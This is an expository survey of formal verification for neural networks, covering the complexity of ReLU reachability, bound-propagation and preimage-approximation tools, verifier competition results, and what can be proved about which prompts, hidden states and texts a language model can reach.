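Deciding whether a ReLU network can reach an output pattern is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues set out to prove in the Reluplex paper. A problem is in the class *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem can be solved by a fast method.

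Their proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into a network. 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with three parts. The network has one input per letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For this clause it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results for all m clauses. It can reach the total m exactly when some choice satisfies them all, provided every input is 0 or 1.

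But a network accepts any real number. If every input is 0.5, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as satisfied, even in a contradictory list. To prevent this, Katz and colleagues added the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input, where ε is a small positive number, and required its value to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that this forces x to be close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that it excludes nothing: at x = 0.5, for example, the expression is 0, which is allowed. They use this expression instead, and require it to be zero:

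ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = |x − ½| − ½.

Its graph is the same V shape as that of y in the small example, moved so that it crosses zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. (Katz and colleagues repaired this part of their proof separately in a later version.)

The original proof had another gap. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the witness as the short proof of a "yes" answer, but they did not show that a witness with a manageable number of digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of active ReLUs, which leaves only one linear programme to solve. A solvable linear programme with rational coefficients always has a reasonably short solution, so a short witness also exists.

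Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It is still NP-hard if every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however, the problem can be solved in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the query's size. The check then remains feasible as the number of inputs and connections grows.

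Proving that an output is unreachable is *coNP-complete*, the counterpart of NP-complete for questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. A witness is a short proof that an output is reachable, but no known form of proof is short for every unreachable output.

### Networks with few inputs

Deciding whether a network is surjective, meaning that it can reach every output, is also hard. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, study networks with one layer of ReLUs and a single output, which is a weighted sum of the ReLUs. Without biases, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If all real inputs are allowed, such a network is therefore surjective exactly when it gives a positive output for some input and a negative output for another. In the small example, z takes both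 signs and reaches every real number, while y is never negative. Adding biases to the ReLUs doesn't change whether the network is surjective, because they shift the output by a limited amount while the rest of it can grow without limit.

Finding an input with a nonzero output is easy, unless the output is zero everywhere. If that output is negative, the network is surjective exactly when some input gives a positive output. A basic verification query, checking that the output never exceeds zero, fails under the same condition. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding surjectivity is NP-complete for these networks.

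Their proof uses a puzzle in which each pair of people in a group has a positive or negative score. The task is to decide whether the group can be divided into two teams so that the scores of all pairs with one person on each team add up to more than zero. The matching network takes one number xᵢ per person and outputs the sum of wᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs, where wᵢⱼ is the pair's score. If everyone on one team gets a 1 and everyone on the other gets a 0, the output is the total for that division. Froese and colleagues show that the output can be positive only if some division has a positive total.

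Froese and colleagues prove that the verification query of whether the output can exceed a given threshold stays hard for any input set that contains a ball, however small, because adjusting the biases can move all the bends in the function into that ball.

The number of inputs matters more. With d inputs and m ReLUs, a surjectivity check needs to try at most 2mᵈ⁻¹ directions in the input space. For 100 ReLUs, that is 20,000 directions with 3 inputs and 2 × 10¹⁸ with 10. Froese and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could keep the exponent from growing with the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can, and that this limit also applies to network verification in general.

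Injectivity is easier to decide, at least for a single layer of ReLUs. Such a layer is injective exactly when, for each input, the active ReLUs carry enough information to recover that input. The hidden layer of the small example meets this condition, since x can be recovered from h₁ when it is positive and from h₂ when it is negative. Without h₂, all negative inputs would produce the same output. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding injectivity is coNP-complete, but for d inputs their algorithm needs at most about (d + 1)ᵈ polynomial-time steps. That is 64 steps for 3 inputs, however many ReLUs the layer has, but more than 10²⁰⁰ for 100 inputs.

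Nobody has established how hard it is to decide surjectivity for networks with several outputs, but Froese and colleagues suspect that it is harder than any problem in NP. Proving surjectivity requires showing that every output has an input that produces it. Checking a single output pattern only requires finding one such input or showing that none exists, so that problem remains in NP however many outputs the network has.

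### What worst-case hardness predicts

NP-completeness limits what a method can guarantee across all networks, including artificial ones that encode logic puzzles, but it does not predict how long checking one trained network will take. The 45 ACAS Xu networks are all the same size, yet one proof took Katz and colleagues 8 minutes, another took 50 hours, and a third query ran out of time. The size of the input set also affects the running time in practice, although the theorem covers even tiny sets. For one encounter, it took four hours to prove that changing the input numbers by up to 0.1 could not alter the advisory. For changes of up to 0.01, it took six seconds, probably because most ReLUs can't switch state within such a small region.

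Unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions, every complete verifier will be slow on some queries. Better engineering can reduce the number of timeouts but not eliminate them. Sälzer and Lange conclude that a practically useful class of networks with a guaranteed fast check is unlikely to exist. Verifiers may still be fast on most of the networks people train, but only experiments can show whether they are.

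### Certifying that no two inputs share an output

Mixed-integer programmes can also check whether a network is injective. Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, put two copies of the same network into one programme. The copies may receive different inputs but must produce the same output, and the solver maximises the distance between the inputs. If the maximum distance is zero, the network is injective on the input set. Otherwise, the solver returns two different inputs with the same output.

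For the output y = |x| on [−1, 1], the solver would return 1 and −1. On [0, 1], the largest distance is zero, so y is injective there. Cui and colleagues repeat the check on regions of different sizes to find the largest one around a chosen input on which the network is injective. They also ask how far the chosen input is from the nearest other input with the same output. Around x = 0.4, the largest region on which y is injective is [0, 0.8], which extends 0.4 in each direction. The nearest other input that gives y = 0.4 is −0.4, at a distance of 0.8.

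The first test used a random network with one input, two layers of ten ReLUs and one output. The network was injective within 0.157 of one chosen input, 0.322 of a second and 0.214 of a third. The nearest other input with the same output as the second was 0.553 away from it.

Cui and colleagues were mainly interested in networks that predict how a physical system changes over time. In the systems they consider, two different states never evolve into the same state, so a network that gives both the same prediction has made an error. They show that a simple step-by-step simulation of the Brusselator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction, can also make this error, taking three different states to the same next state. Shorter time steps gave larger injective regions, both in the simulation and in a network trained to imitate it.

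In another experiment, they trained a network with two layers of 32 ReLUs to predict the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model with two state variables. The network was injective as long as both variables stayed within 3.08 of zero, which covers the training range of −3 to 3. They then made nine smaller versions by setting 40% to 60% of the weights to zero, and checked where the original network's output could be calculated from each smaller network's output. For eight versions, this region also covered the training range. For the ninth, which had half its weights set to zero, it extended only to 2.65. Removing those weights had made the network give the same output for two inputs within the training range that had different outputs in the original.

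These networks are very small, and the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs in the programme. Cui and colleagues name larger networks and classifiers as future work. But a ReLU classifier with fewer outputs than inputs can't be injective on any region with an interior, because wherever the network is linear, moving the input in some direction leaves all outputs unchanged.

If a network has as many outputs as inputs, an injectivity certificate also shows that some outputs are reachable. By another theorem of Brouwer's, a continuous function that is injective on a region around an input reaches every output sufficiently close to that input's output. For instance, y is injective around x = 0.4 and reaches all values near 0.4. It is not injective around x = 0, and it never reaches values just below its output there, y = 0. The theorem doesn't give the distance within which outputs are reachable,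 so a verifier still has to check any particular output pattern.

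## Proving unreachability in larger networks with bounds and preimages

Exact methods are slow because they have to work out which combinations of ReLU states are possible. For larger networks, most verifiers start with a less precise calculation. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce from the input set, and usually some it can't. If no output in this set matches the output pattern, the pattern is unreachable. If one does, the verdict is unknown, because the network may not be able to produce it.

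### Bounds on the small network

The simplest such set comes from *interval arithmetic*, which bounds each unit's value using the ranges of the units before it. In the small network, x lies in [−1, 1], so h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1]. Therefore y = h₁ + h₂ lies in [0, 2] and z = h₁ − h₂ lies in [−1, 1]. These ranges include outputs that match the pattern "y at least 0.9 and z between −0.5 and 0.5", so the verdict is unknown.

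For y to equal 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic allows this because it keeps only the range of each unit and loses the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x.

*Linear relaxation* preserves that connection by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. If a ReLU's input t lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is at least 0, at least t, and at most u(t − l)/(u − l). The three lines form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. For the small network, the upper lines are

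h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding them cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1, so the upper bound on y equals its true maximum. But the relaxation still allows x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0, the false solution that the mixed-integer solver found before its first split, so the verdict is still unknown.

Solving a linear programme for every bound takes too long in a large network. Faster tools bound each ReLU from below with a single line, h ≥ αt, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. They then carry the resulting inequalities back through the network layer by layer. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so the tools can use gradient ascent to look for the values that give the tightest one. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

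### Using the output pattern as a constraint

The calculations so far used only the limits on the input. A witness would also have to match the output pattern, so a verifier can assume that it does and look for a contradiction.

In the triangle relaxation, h₁ is at least x and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2, so z is at least (3x − 1)/2. A witness needs a z of at most 0.5, which forces x to be at most 2/3. By symmetry, x is at least −2/3. This narrower range gives lower triangles:

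h₁ ≤ (x + 2/3)/2 and h₂ ≤ (2/3 − x)/2.

Adding them gives y ≤ 2/3. A witness needs y ≥ 0.9, so none exists. The proof did not require splitting the problem into cases.

Repeating the step gives tighter bounds. If the pattern required only y ≥ 0.6, the first round's limit of 2/3 would be too high to exclude it. A second round narrows x to between −5/9 and 5/9 and lowers the limit on y to 5/9, or about 0.56, which excludes the pattern. Further rounds bring the limit closer to 0.5, the true maximum of y when z is between −0.5 and 0.5.

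Kotha and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called INVPROP. Some earlier methods also used the output pattern to tighten bounds, but they had to solve linear programmes. INVPROP instead gives each inequality in the pattern a multiplier, γ, that is zero or positive. Any input that satisfies z ≤ 0.5 also satisfies

x ≤ x + γ(0.5 − z) ≤ x + γ(1 − 1.5x),

where the second step uses the lower bound on z. With γ = 0, the pattern has no effect and the limit on x is still 1. With γ = 1/3, the right-hand side is 0.5x + 1/3, which is at most 0.83. With γ = 2/3, x cancels on the right and the limit is 2/3. Because every γ gives a true bound, INVPROP can search for a good value by gradient ascent and stop at any point without becoming unsound.

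The algorithm starts with ordinary bounds for every unit. It then works from the last layer to the first, tightening each unit's lower and upper bounds, and repeats this pass until the bounds stop improving. It needs more than one pass because a unit's bounds now depend on later layers as well as earlier ones. In one experiment, the repeated passes tightened the bounds on a hidden layer by two orders of magnitude.

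This is especially useful for queries about the whole input space. Kotha and colleagues point out that bounds derived from the input alone are almost vacuous when the input only has to be valid.

### What INVPROP gained in experiments

Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a simple moving object with two state variables, steered by a small network. They wanted to know which states would put the object inside an obstacle ten steps later, so they chained ten copies of the network and the equations of motion into one 21-layer network. INVPROP took 18 seconds to enclose these states in a region 1.46 times as large as the true one. An earlier method, ReBreach-LP, took 43 seconds and gave a region about 4,000 times as large as the true one.

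For a simulated drone with six state variables, INVPROP took 214 seconds and ReBreach-LP took 662. INVPROP's region was also much smaller. The paper gives the factor as 257, but the volumes it lists, 0.064 and 0.0000249, differ by a factor of about 2,570.

Kotha and colleagues also added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier based on linear bounds. They tested the combination on *robustness* queries, which check whether any small change to a given image can alter the network's answer. On 200 queries about handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN proved 149 images robust without INVPROP and 154 with it. An older tool that used linear programmes to exploit the output pattern proved 133. Its average time per query ranged from 13 minutes to two and a half hours, depending on the network, compared with 1 to 9 seconds for INVPROP.

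The largest network in these tests was an object detector with 167,000 units. Simple bounds settled 348 of the 464 queries in under four seconds each. α,β-CROWN proved 48 of the remaining 116 within five minutes each, and INVPROP proved six more, but over half of the 116 still timed out. Kotha and colleagues used the output pattern to tighten bounds only in the last two hidden layers of this network, because the time needed to tighten every layer grows with the square of the network's depth.

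### Splitting the queries that remain unknown

If the bounds are too loose to settle a query, the verifier can split the query and bound each part separately. This is the branch and bound procedure from the previous section, with fast linear bounds in place of a linear programme for each branch. In the small network, splitting the input range at x = 0 is enough, because each ReLU stays either active or inactive throughout each half.

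A verifier can split either the range of an input or the state of a ReLU. Splitting inputs works well when a network has few inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five, so halving the range of each gives 32 boxes. A network that takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers for image networks therefore mostly split on ReLUs. In each branch, the chosen ReLU no longer adds error to the bounds.

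The number of branches depends heavily on which ReLU the verifier splits first. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) compared ten scoring rules for this choice. The best rules estimated how much error each ReLU's relaxation added to the final output. A rule meant to divide the inputs evenly between the two branches led to slower progress.

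Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a tool that shows how far the usual initial search for a witness can go without branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a gradient search, then calculates linear bounds, and never splits. On the ACAS Xu queries, it found 38 of the 47 witnesses that the best tools found, but only 54 of their 139 proofs. Across the main track, it found 1,007 witnesses and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, found 1,182 and 1,982. (SuperSimple also got results on fewer benchmarks, so the overall figures exaggerate the value of splitting somewhat.)

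In short, search finds most of the known witnesses, and the heavy machinery is mainly needed for the proofs.

### Approximating the preimage from inside and outside

Linear bounds can also describe which inputs produce a pattern. In the small network, for example, the true preimage of the pattern "y at least 0.9" is the inputs from −1 to −0.9 and from 0.9 to 1, which make up 10% of the input set.

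Since h₁ ≥ x and h₂ ≥ 0, y is at least x, so every input from 0.9 to 1 must produce the pattern. These inputs form an *under-approximation*, a set that lies inside the preimage. An *over-approximation* is a set that contains the preimage. The upper bound y ≤ 1 doesn't exclude any input, so the over-approximation it gives is the entire interval [−1, 1], which is ten times as large as the preimage. Splitting the interval at x = 0 makes both approximations exact.

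If an under-approximation contains any input, that input is a witness that the pattern is reachable. If an over-approximation is empty, the pattern is unreachable. An empty under-approximation or a non-empty over-approximation does not settle whether the pattern is reachable.

PREMAP, developed by Zhang and colleagues, computes both kinds of approximation as collections of flat-sided regions. It repeatedly splits the part of the input set where the approximation and the preimage differ most in volume, then recalculates the bounds there. It can stop at any time and still return a valid approximation.

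The volumes allow a more detailed answer than "reachable" or "unreachable". In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a network reads a car's position and chooses one of four parking lots. An under-approximation can prove that the network chooses the first lot for at least 90% of the positions in that lot. An over-approximation can't prove this, because it may include positions where the network chooses another lot.

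PREMAP estimates the volumes by random sampling, so they are less certain than the regions themselves. PREMAP2, an improved version by Björklund and colleagues, adds confidence intervals, which were usually less than one percentage point wide with 2,000 samples. Even so, an estimated volume of zero does not prove unreachability, and neither does a series of tests that finds no witness. A proof has to show that every part of the input set is free of witnesses, including the parts where no sample landed.

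Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 on 32 by 32 pixel images of traffic signs with a small rectangle covered, as if by a sticker. The rectangle measured between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels, and the input set contained every possible colouring of it. The output pattern was the classifier keeping its original answer. One network was fully connected, with three layers of 300 ReLUs. The other was a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, with 28,800 ReLUs in its first layer alone. An under-approximation counted as complete when it covered at least 90% of the estimated preimage, and an over-approximation when it was at most 10% too large. Each run was limited to ten minutes on one GPU.

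| Network | Approximation | PREMAP: completed, average time | PREMAP2: completed, average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Under | 50%, 310 s | 85%, 109 s |
| Convolutional | Under | 36%, 392 s | 70%, 204 s |
| Fully connected | Over | 86%, 89 s | 94%, 42 s |
| Convolutional | Over | 89%, 75 s | 94%, 39 s |

The high completion rates for over-approximations are not very impressive, because most colourings leave the classifier's answer unchanged. The preimage therefore nearly fills the input set, and the whole input set is often a good enough over-approximation from the start. The under-approximations are more informative, but a completed one can miss a tenth of the preimage. Proving that no sticker changes the answer would require an under-approximation that covers every colouring.

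The stopping rule doesn't suit unreachable patterns either. It divides the volume of the approximation by the volume of the preimage, and the preimage of an unreachable pattern has zero volume. A user who wants a proof would have to keep the tool running until the over-approximation is empty.

PREMAP2 also did better on small controllers. For a simulated lunar lander, PREMAP covered 49% of the preimage within the ten-minute limit, while PREMAP2 reached the 75% target in 30 seconds. On the hardest of the five control tasks, PREMAP covered essentially nothing and PREMAP2 covered 47%. Both tools had to split on ReLUs in this comparison, and Björklund and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the inputs might suit two of the tasks better, including the hardest.

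INVPROP produces only over-approximations, so it can certify that the first section's classifier, which can abstain on unfamiliar inputs, abstains throughout some region, but not that it gives an ordinary answer throughout another. PREMAP2 can certify both because it also produces under-approximations. On this network, which has two inputs and two hidden layers of 200 units, INVPROP's over-approximation was 14% too large and took 12 seconds on a GPU. PREMAP2 reached its 10% target in 2.9 seconds without a GPU, and took another 6.9 seconds for the under-approximation.

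### What current verifiers can handle

The annual verifier competition gives the best overview of what verifiers can do. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in its main track, up from eight teams and 16 benchmarks the year before, according to Kaulen and colleagues. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of roughly 3,400 queries, or about 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Both combine linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU.

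The overall percentage makes the field look more advanced than it is. Almost a third of the queries concern two networks with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. A benchmark also entered the main track only if at least half of those taking part voted for it, and participants had little reason to vote for one their tools couldn't handle. The results for individual benchmarks vary much more, as these examples from Ladner and colleagues show.

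| Benchmark | Weights and biases | Inputs | Input set | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | All states within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of aircraft states | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Mostly changes to a few sensor readings | 62 of 62 |
| Generated road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Small ranges of each input | 20 of 21 |
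| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one photograph | 160 of 200 |

Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex, which took days on some of the ACAS Xu queries. Three tools now settle all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

To make the CIFAR-100 benchmark difficult, its proposers removed the queries that simple linear bounds could prove. SuperSimple therefore proved none of the remaining queries, though it found all 33 known witnesses. α,β-CROWN found the same witnesses, proved 127 queries, and left 40 undecided after 100 seconds each.

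A new benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about six such networks, and 2,994 were still undecided after 1,000 seconds. The competition used 60 queries of varying difficulty, including 18 of the undecided ones. The best tool settled 38 of the 60.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it was trained. In the preliminary runs, α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.3% of queries for one network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 of a pixel's full range. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, it timed out on only 1.3%, even though these queries allowed the larger changes. But the second network labelled only 58% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 85% for the first.

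The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an older image classifier with 138 million weights and biases and 150,528 inputs. Its benchmark has 18 queries, and the easiest ones allow only a single pixel to change. To make the transformers feasible to verify, their proposers used only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights and biases, and replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler kind.

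### From one photograph to every possible image

Most of the image queries in the competition allow only slight changes to a particular image. In one benchmark, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. An unreachability check often needs a much larger input set. To show that a classifier can never output "stop sign", the verifier has to cover every possible image.

As with the ACAS Xu networks, unreachability is easier to prove in a small neighbourhood because few ReLUs can switch state there. If x is within 0.1 of 0.4 in the small network, h₁ is always active and h₂ is always inactive, so even interval arithmetic is exact. Both y and z lie between 0.3 and 0.5, so the pattern "y at least 0.9 and z between −0.5 and 0.5" is impossible. Over the whole interval [−1, 1], both ReLUs can switch, and interval arithmetic fails.

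The difference is far greater for an image. If the verifier allows each pixel value to be anything from 0 to 1, rather than within 1/255 of a given value, the input range of each ReLU in the first layer becomes 127.5 times as wide. Far more ReLUs can then switch, and their relaxation errors add up through the later layers. Combining proofs about small neighbourhoods is also impractical, since covering every colour image of 32 by 32 pixels would take 128³⁰⁷², or about 10⁶⁴⁷³, of them.

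Verifiers can already cover the whole input space of some small networks with few inputs, such as those in the safety-certificate benchmark. Its proposers stress that most other benchmarks cover only small neighbourhoods or part of the state space. PREMAP2's sticker experiments fall in between, because at most 108 of the 3,072 inputs could vary, but each of those could take any value. A verifier run over all possible inputs to an ordinary image classifier is likely to return "unknown", unless the output layer alone rules out the class or a search finds a witness.

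One way around this is to describe the images with fewer numbers. In the benchmark of generated road images, one network turns five numbers into a picture of a car ahead, and a second network estimates the distance to that car. One number sets the intended distance, and the other four vary the surroundings. The verifier treats both networks as one, so it has to cover five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 queries, even though the largest combined network has 68 million weights and biases. But each query covered only small ranges of the five numbers, and a proof applies only to images that the first network can generate.

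## What can be proved about prompts and generated text

The verifiers in the previous section handle inputs that can take any value in a range. A language model reads a *prompt*, a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and can read only a limited number of tokens at once, its *context length*. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, and a program could in principle run the model on all of them. If a given output never appeared, that would prove the model can't produce it.

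In practice there are far too many prompts to check one by one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context length of 1,024, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts. A program could check all 2.5 billion two-token prompts, but there are about 127 trillion three-token prompts.

A verifier could instead draw a box around the embeddings of all tokens and calculate bounds over the whole box. A proof for the box would cover every prompt. But almost none of the vectors in the box are token embeddings, so the bounds would probably be too loose to prove anything. The transformers in the 2026 verifier competition had only two or three layers, far fewer than a full-sized language model.

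The target of the query also affects what can be proved. The target may be an internal state of the model, the next token, a whole text, or a behaviour described in words, such as "gives instructions for making a poison". A program can compare internal states number by number, but no formula defines a behaviour described in words.

### Different prompts produce different internal states

After each block, a transformer has a vector for every position in the prompt, called the *hidden state* at that position. The final hidden state at the last position determines the next token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost never produce the same final hidden state there. The theorem covers models like GPT-2, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. It assumes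 that

- the vocabulary and the context length are finite,
- every component is *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness that GeLU has and ReLU lacks,
- the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a bell curve, and
- training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, the function from prompts to final states is injective with probability 1.

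Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between the states of two prompts as a function of the weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. They construct one setting of the weights for which the two states differ, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the weights that give any pair the same state still have measure zero, and random starting weights avoid them with probability 1. They then show that gradient descent can't map a set of weights with positive volume into a set of measure zero, so training doesn't make the states of two prompts coincide either.

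Suppose a model had a single weight w, and two prompts gave the states w and w². The states would be equal only at w = 0 and w = 1, and a randomly drawn w would be neither. If the states were ReLU(w) and ReLU(2w), they would be equal for every negative w, which is why the theorem requires smooth components.

Real models meet these assumptions only approximately. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, not with plain gradient descent. Computers also round numbers. A final state in the smallest GPT-2 consists of 768 numbers, and if a program stores each in 16 bits, there are at most 2¹²²⁸⁸, or about 10³⁶⁹⁹, different states. There are more possible prompts than that, so some prompts must share a state, whatever the weights. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about exact real numbers, and nobody is likely to come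 across such a pair by chance.

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and computer code, comparing all 5 billion pairs in each of several models. They found none. The closest two final states in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart, and the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each, which gave about 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B, and again found no collisions. They found none in models with weights stored in 4 or 8 bits either, but the counting argument concerns the precision of the states, which this test did not reduce.

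Injectivity does not help determine which internal states are reachable. In exact arithmetic, a finite number of prompts can reach only finitely many points in a 768-dimensional space, so almost every internal state is unreachable.

### Recovering a prompt from its hidden states

If no two prompts share a state, the state identifies the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in an algorithm called SipIt, which needs the hidden states at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that state. The second state depends only on the first two tokens, and the first is now known, so SipIt only has to search for the second. It repeats this for each remaining token.

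SipIt needs at most T × V trials to recover a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, that is about a million trials, compared with 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. In a test on 100 such prompts, it recovered every token and took an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every token, but took an average of 65 minutes per prompt.

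Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a variant that adjusts an embedding, which need not match any token, until the model's state is close to the target. Only then does it test the real tokens nearest to that embedding, and it repeats this search for each position. With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, the variant recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the additional candidates, but another of their experiments reached about 84% with 2,000 steps and only 2,000 candidates, so the extra steps probably contributed about half of it. In a direct comparison, SipIt recovered all the prompts and was at least 27 times faster.

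These results matter mostly for privacy, because a company that stores hidden states is in effect storing its users' text. A prompt should also be recoverable in principle from the last position's state alone, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

### Proving that no prompt produces a sequence of states

SipIt assumes that the states came from a real prompt, but its method implies that the same search could also prove that no prompt produces a given sequence of states. Suppose someone supplies 20 vectors and claims that they are GPT-2's hidden states for some text. If none of the 50,257 tokens reproduces the first vector, the claim is false. If one does, the search keeps that token and moves on to the second position. If every token fails at any position, no prompt can produce the sequence.

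The proof doesn't rely on the injectivity theorem, because if two tokens matched at one position, the program could follow both. Injectivity only makes such double matches unlikely, which keeps the number of trials within T × V.

A failed search is a proof only if the program has tried every token, so a proof takes longer than a successful recovery. On a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt needed to try only 0.21% of the vocabulary per position on average, but a proof requires trying all of it at the position where the search fails. Judging by the random-order test, that would take about six and a half minutes for GPT-2. Słowikowski and Majewski's method tests a limited number of candidates and then returns the nearest one, so a failed search with it is not a proof.

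Because of rounding, the same prompt can give slightly different states on different hardware, so the program has to accept any state within some tolerance ε of the expected one. If ε is smaller than the rounding differences, the program may reject the correct token and wrongly report that no prompt exists. A proof that no prompt exists therefore needs an ε at least as large as the largest possible rounding difference.

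A larger ε does not invalidate such a proof but makes it harder to obtain. If ε is less than half the distance between the closest two candidate states, at most one token can match, since two states within ε of the same vector are at most 2ε apart. Above that limit, several tokens may match, and the program must follow each one. The program may also accept a sequence that no prompt produces exactly. For example, real hidden states changed by less than ε would pass the check.

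A wide range of error thresholds seems workable. In Słowikowski and Majewski's experiments, the total error stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correctly recovered prompts and was about ten orders of magnitude higher for prompts with a wrong token. But these states came from unaltered runs of GPT-2 at full precision, and the range would be narrower for a model that computes in 16 bits.

The method works only because the states at all positions are available. If only the last state is available, a program can't search one token at a time, and a proof may require running the network on every prompt.

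### Tokens that the model hardly ever saw in training

One question about the next token is whether any prompt makes a given token the most likely one. If the token is unargmaxable, the output layer alone rules this out. Other tokens may in principle be able to rank first but hardly ever do, because the model saw too little of them in training. This happens when developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

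The way training works leaves traces of this in the weights. At each step, gradient descent raises the logit of the correct next token and lowers the others. If x is the feature vector and pᵢ is the probability of a wrong token i, plain gradient descent with step size η changes that token's output vector from wᵢ to

wᵢ − ηpᵢx,

which lowers its logit for x by ηpᵢ‖x‖². A token that never occurs in training is always among the wrong ones, so its output vector keeps moving away from the feature vectors the model produces. Its input embedding, meanwhile, receives no updates from the data, unless the model uses the same vectors for input and output.

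*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) uses such traces to find suspicious tokens in many language models, then asks each model to repeat them. A model that can't repeat a token has a fault, but this doesn't prove that the model can never produce it, because another prompt might still work. The check is still a quick way to get a list of tokens to investigate.

Land and Bartolo also look for tokens that the *tokeniser*, the program that splits text into tokens, never produces. If the input set is all token sequences, a prompt that contains such a token is a valid witness, even though no user could type it. A proof over all token sequences still covers everything a user can type.

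### Why some texts are unreachable, and why that offers little protection

Whether a whole text is reachable depends on how the decoding program chooses tokens. If it samples from the full softmax distribution, every text is reachable from every prompt in exact arithmetic. If each token in a 100-token text has a probability of one in a million, the whole text has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, which is not zero but is too small for the text ever to appear in practice. Greedy decoding gives each prompt one fixed continuation, so a text can be unreachable from a given prompt.

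Most long texts are then unreachable from short prompts, by the same counting argument as for texts generated from a single vector. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ times as many texts of 200 tokens as prompts of up to 100 tokens, so at most one such text in 10⁴⁷⁰ is reachable. But almost all of the unreachable texts are gibberish, and any particular harmful text may still be reachable.

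Theorem B.3 in Jiang and Haghtalab's paper gives another limit on generated output. A transformer with Pre-LayerNorm blocks can turn suitable embeddings into any output vector. The theorem considers what happens if the model then receives its own output vector as the next input and generates a second vector. Each block adds only a bounded correction to the vector at a position, so the whole stack moves it by at most some constant C. If b₁ and b₂ are the two generated vectors, then

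‖b₂ − b₁‖ ≤ C.

No choice of prompt embeddings can produce two successive vectors that are further apart.

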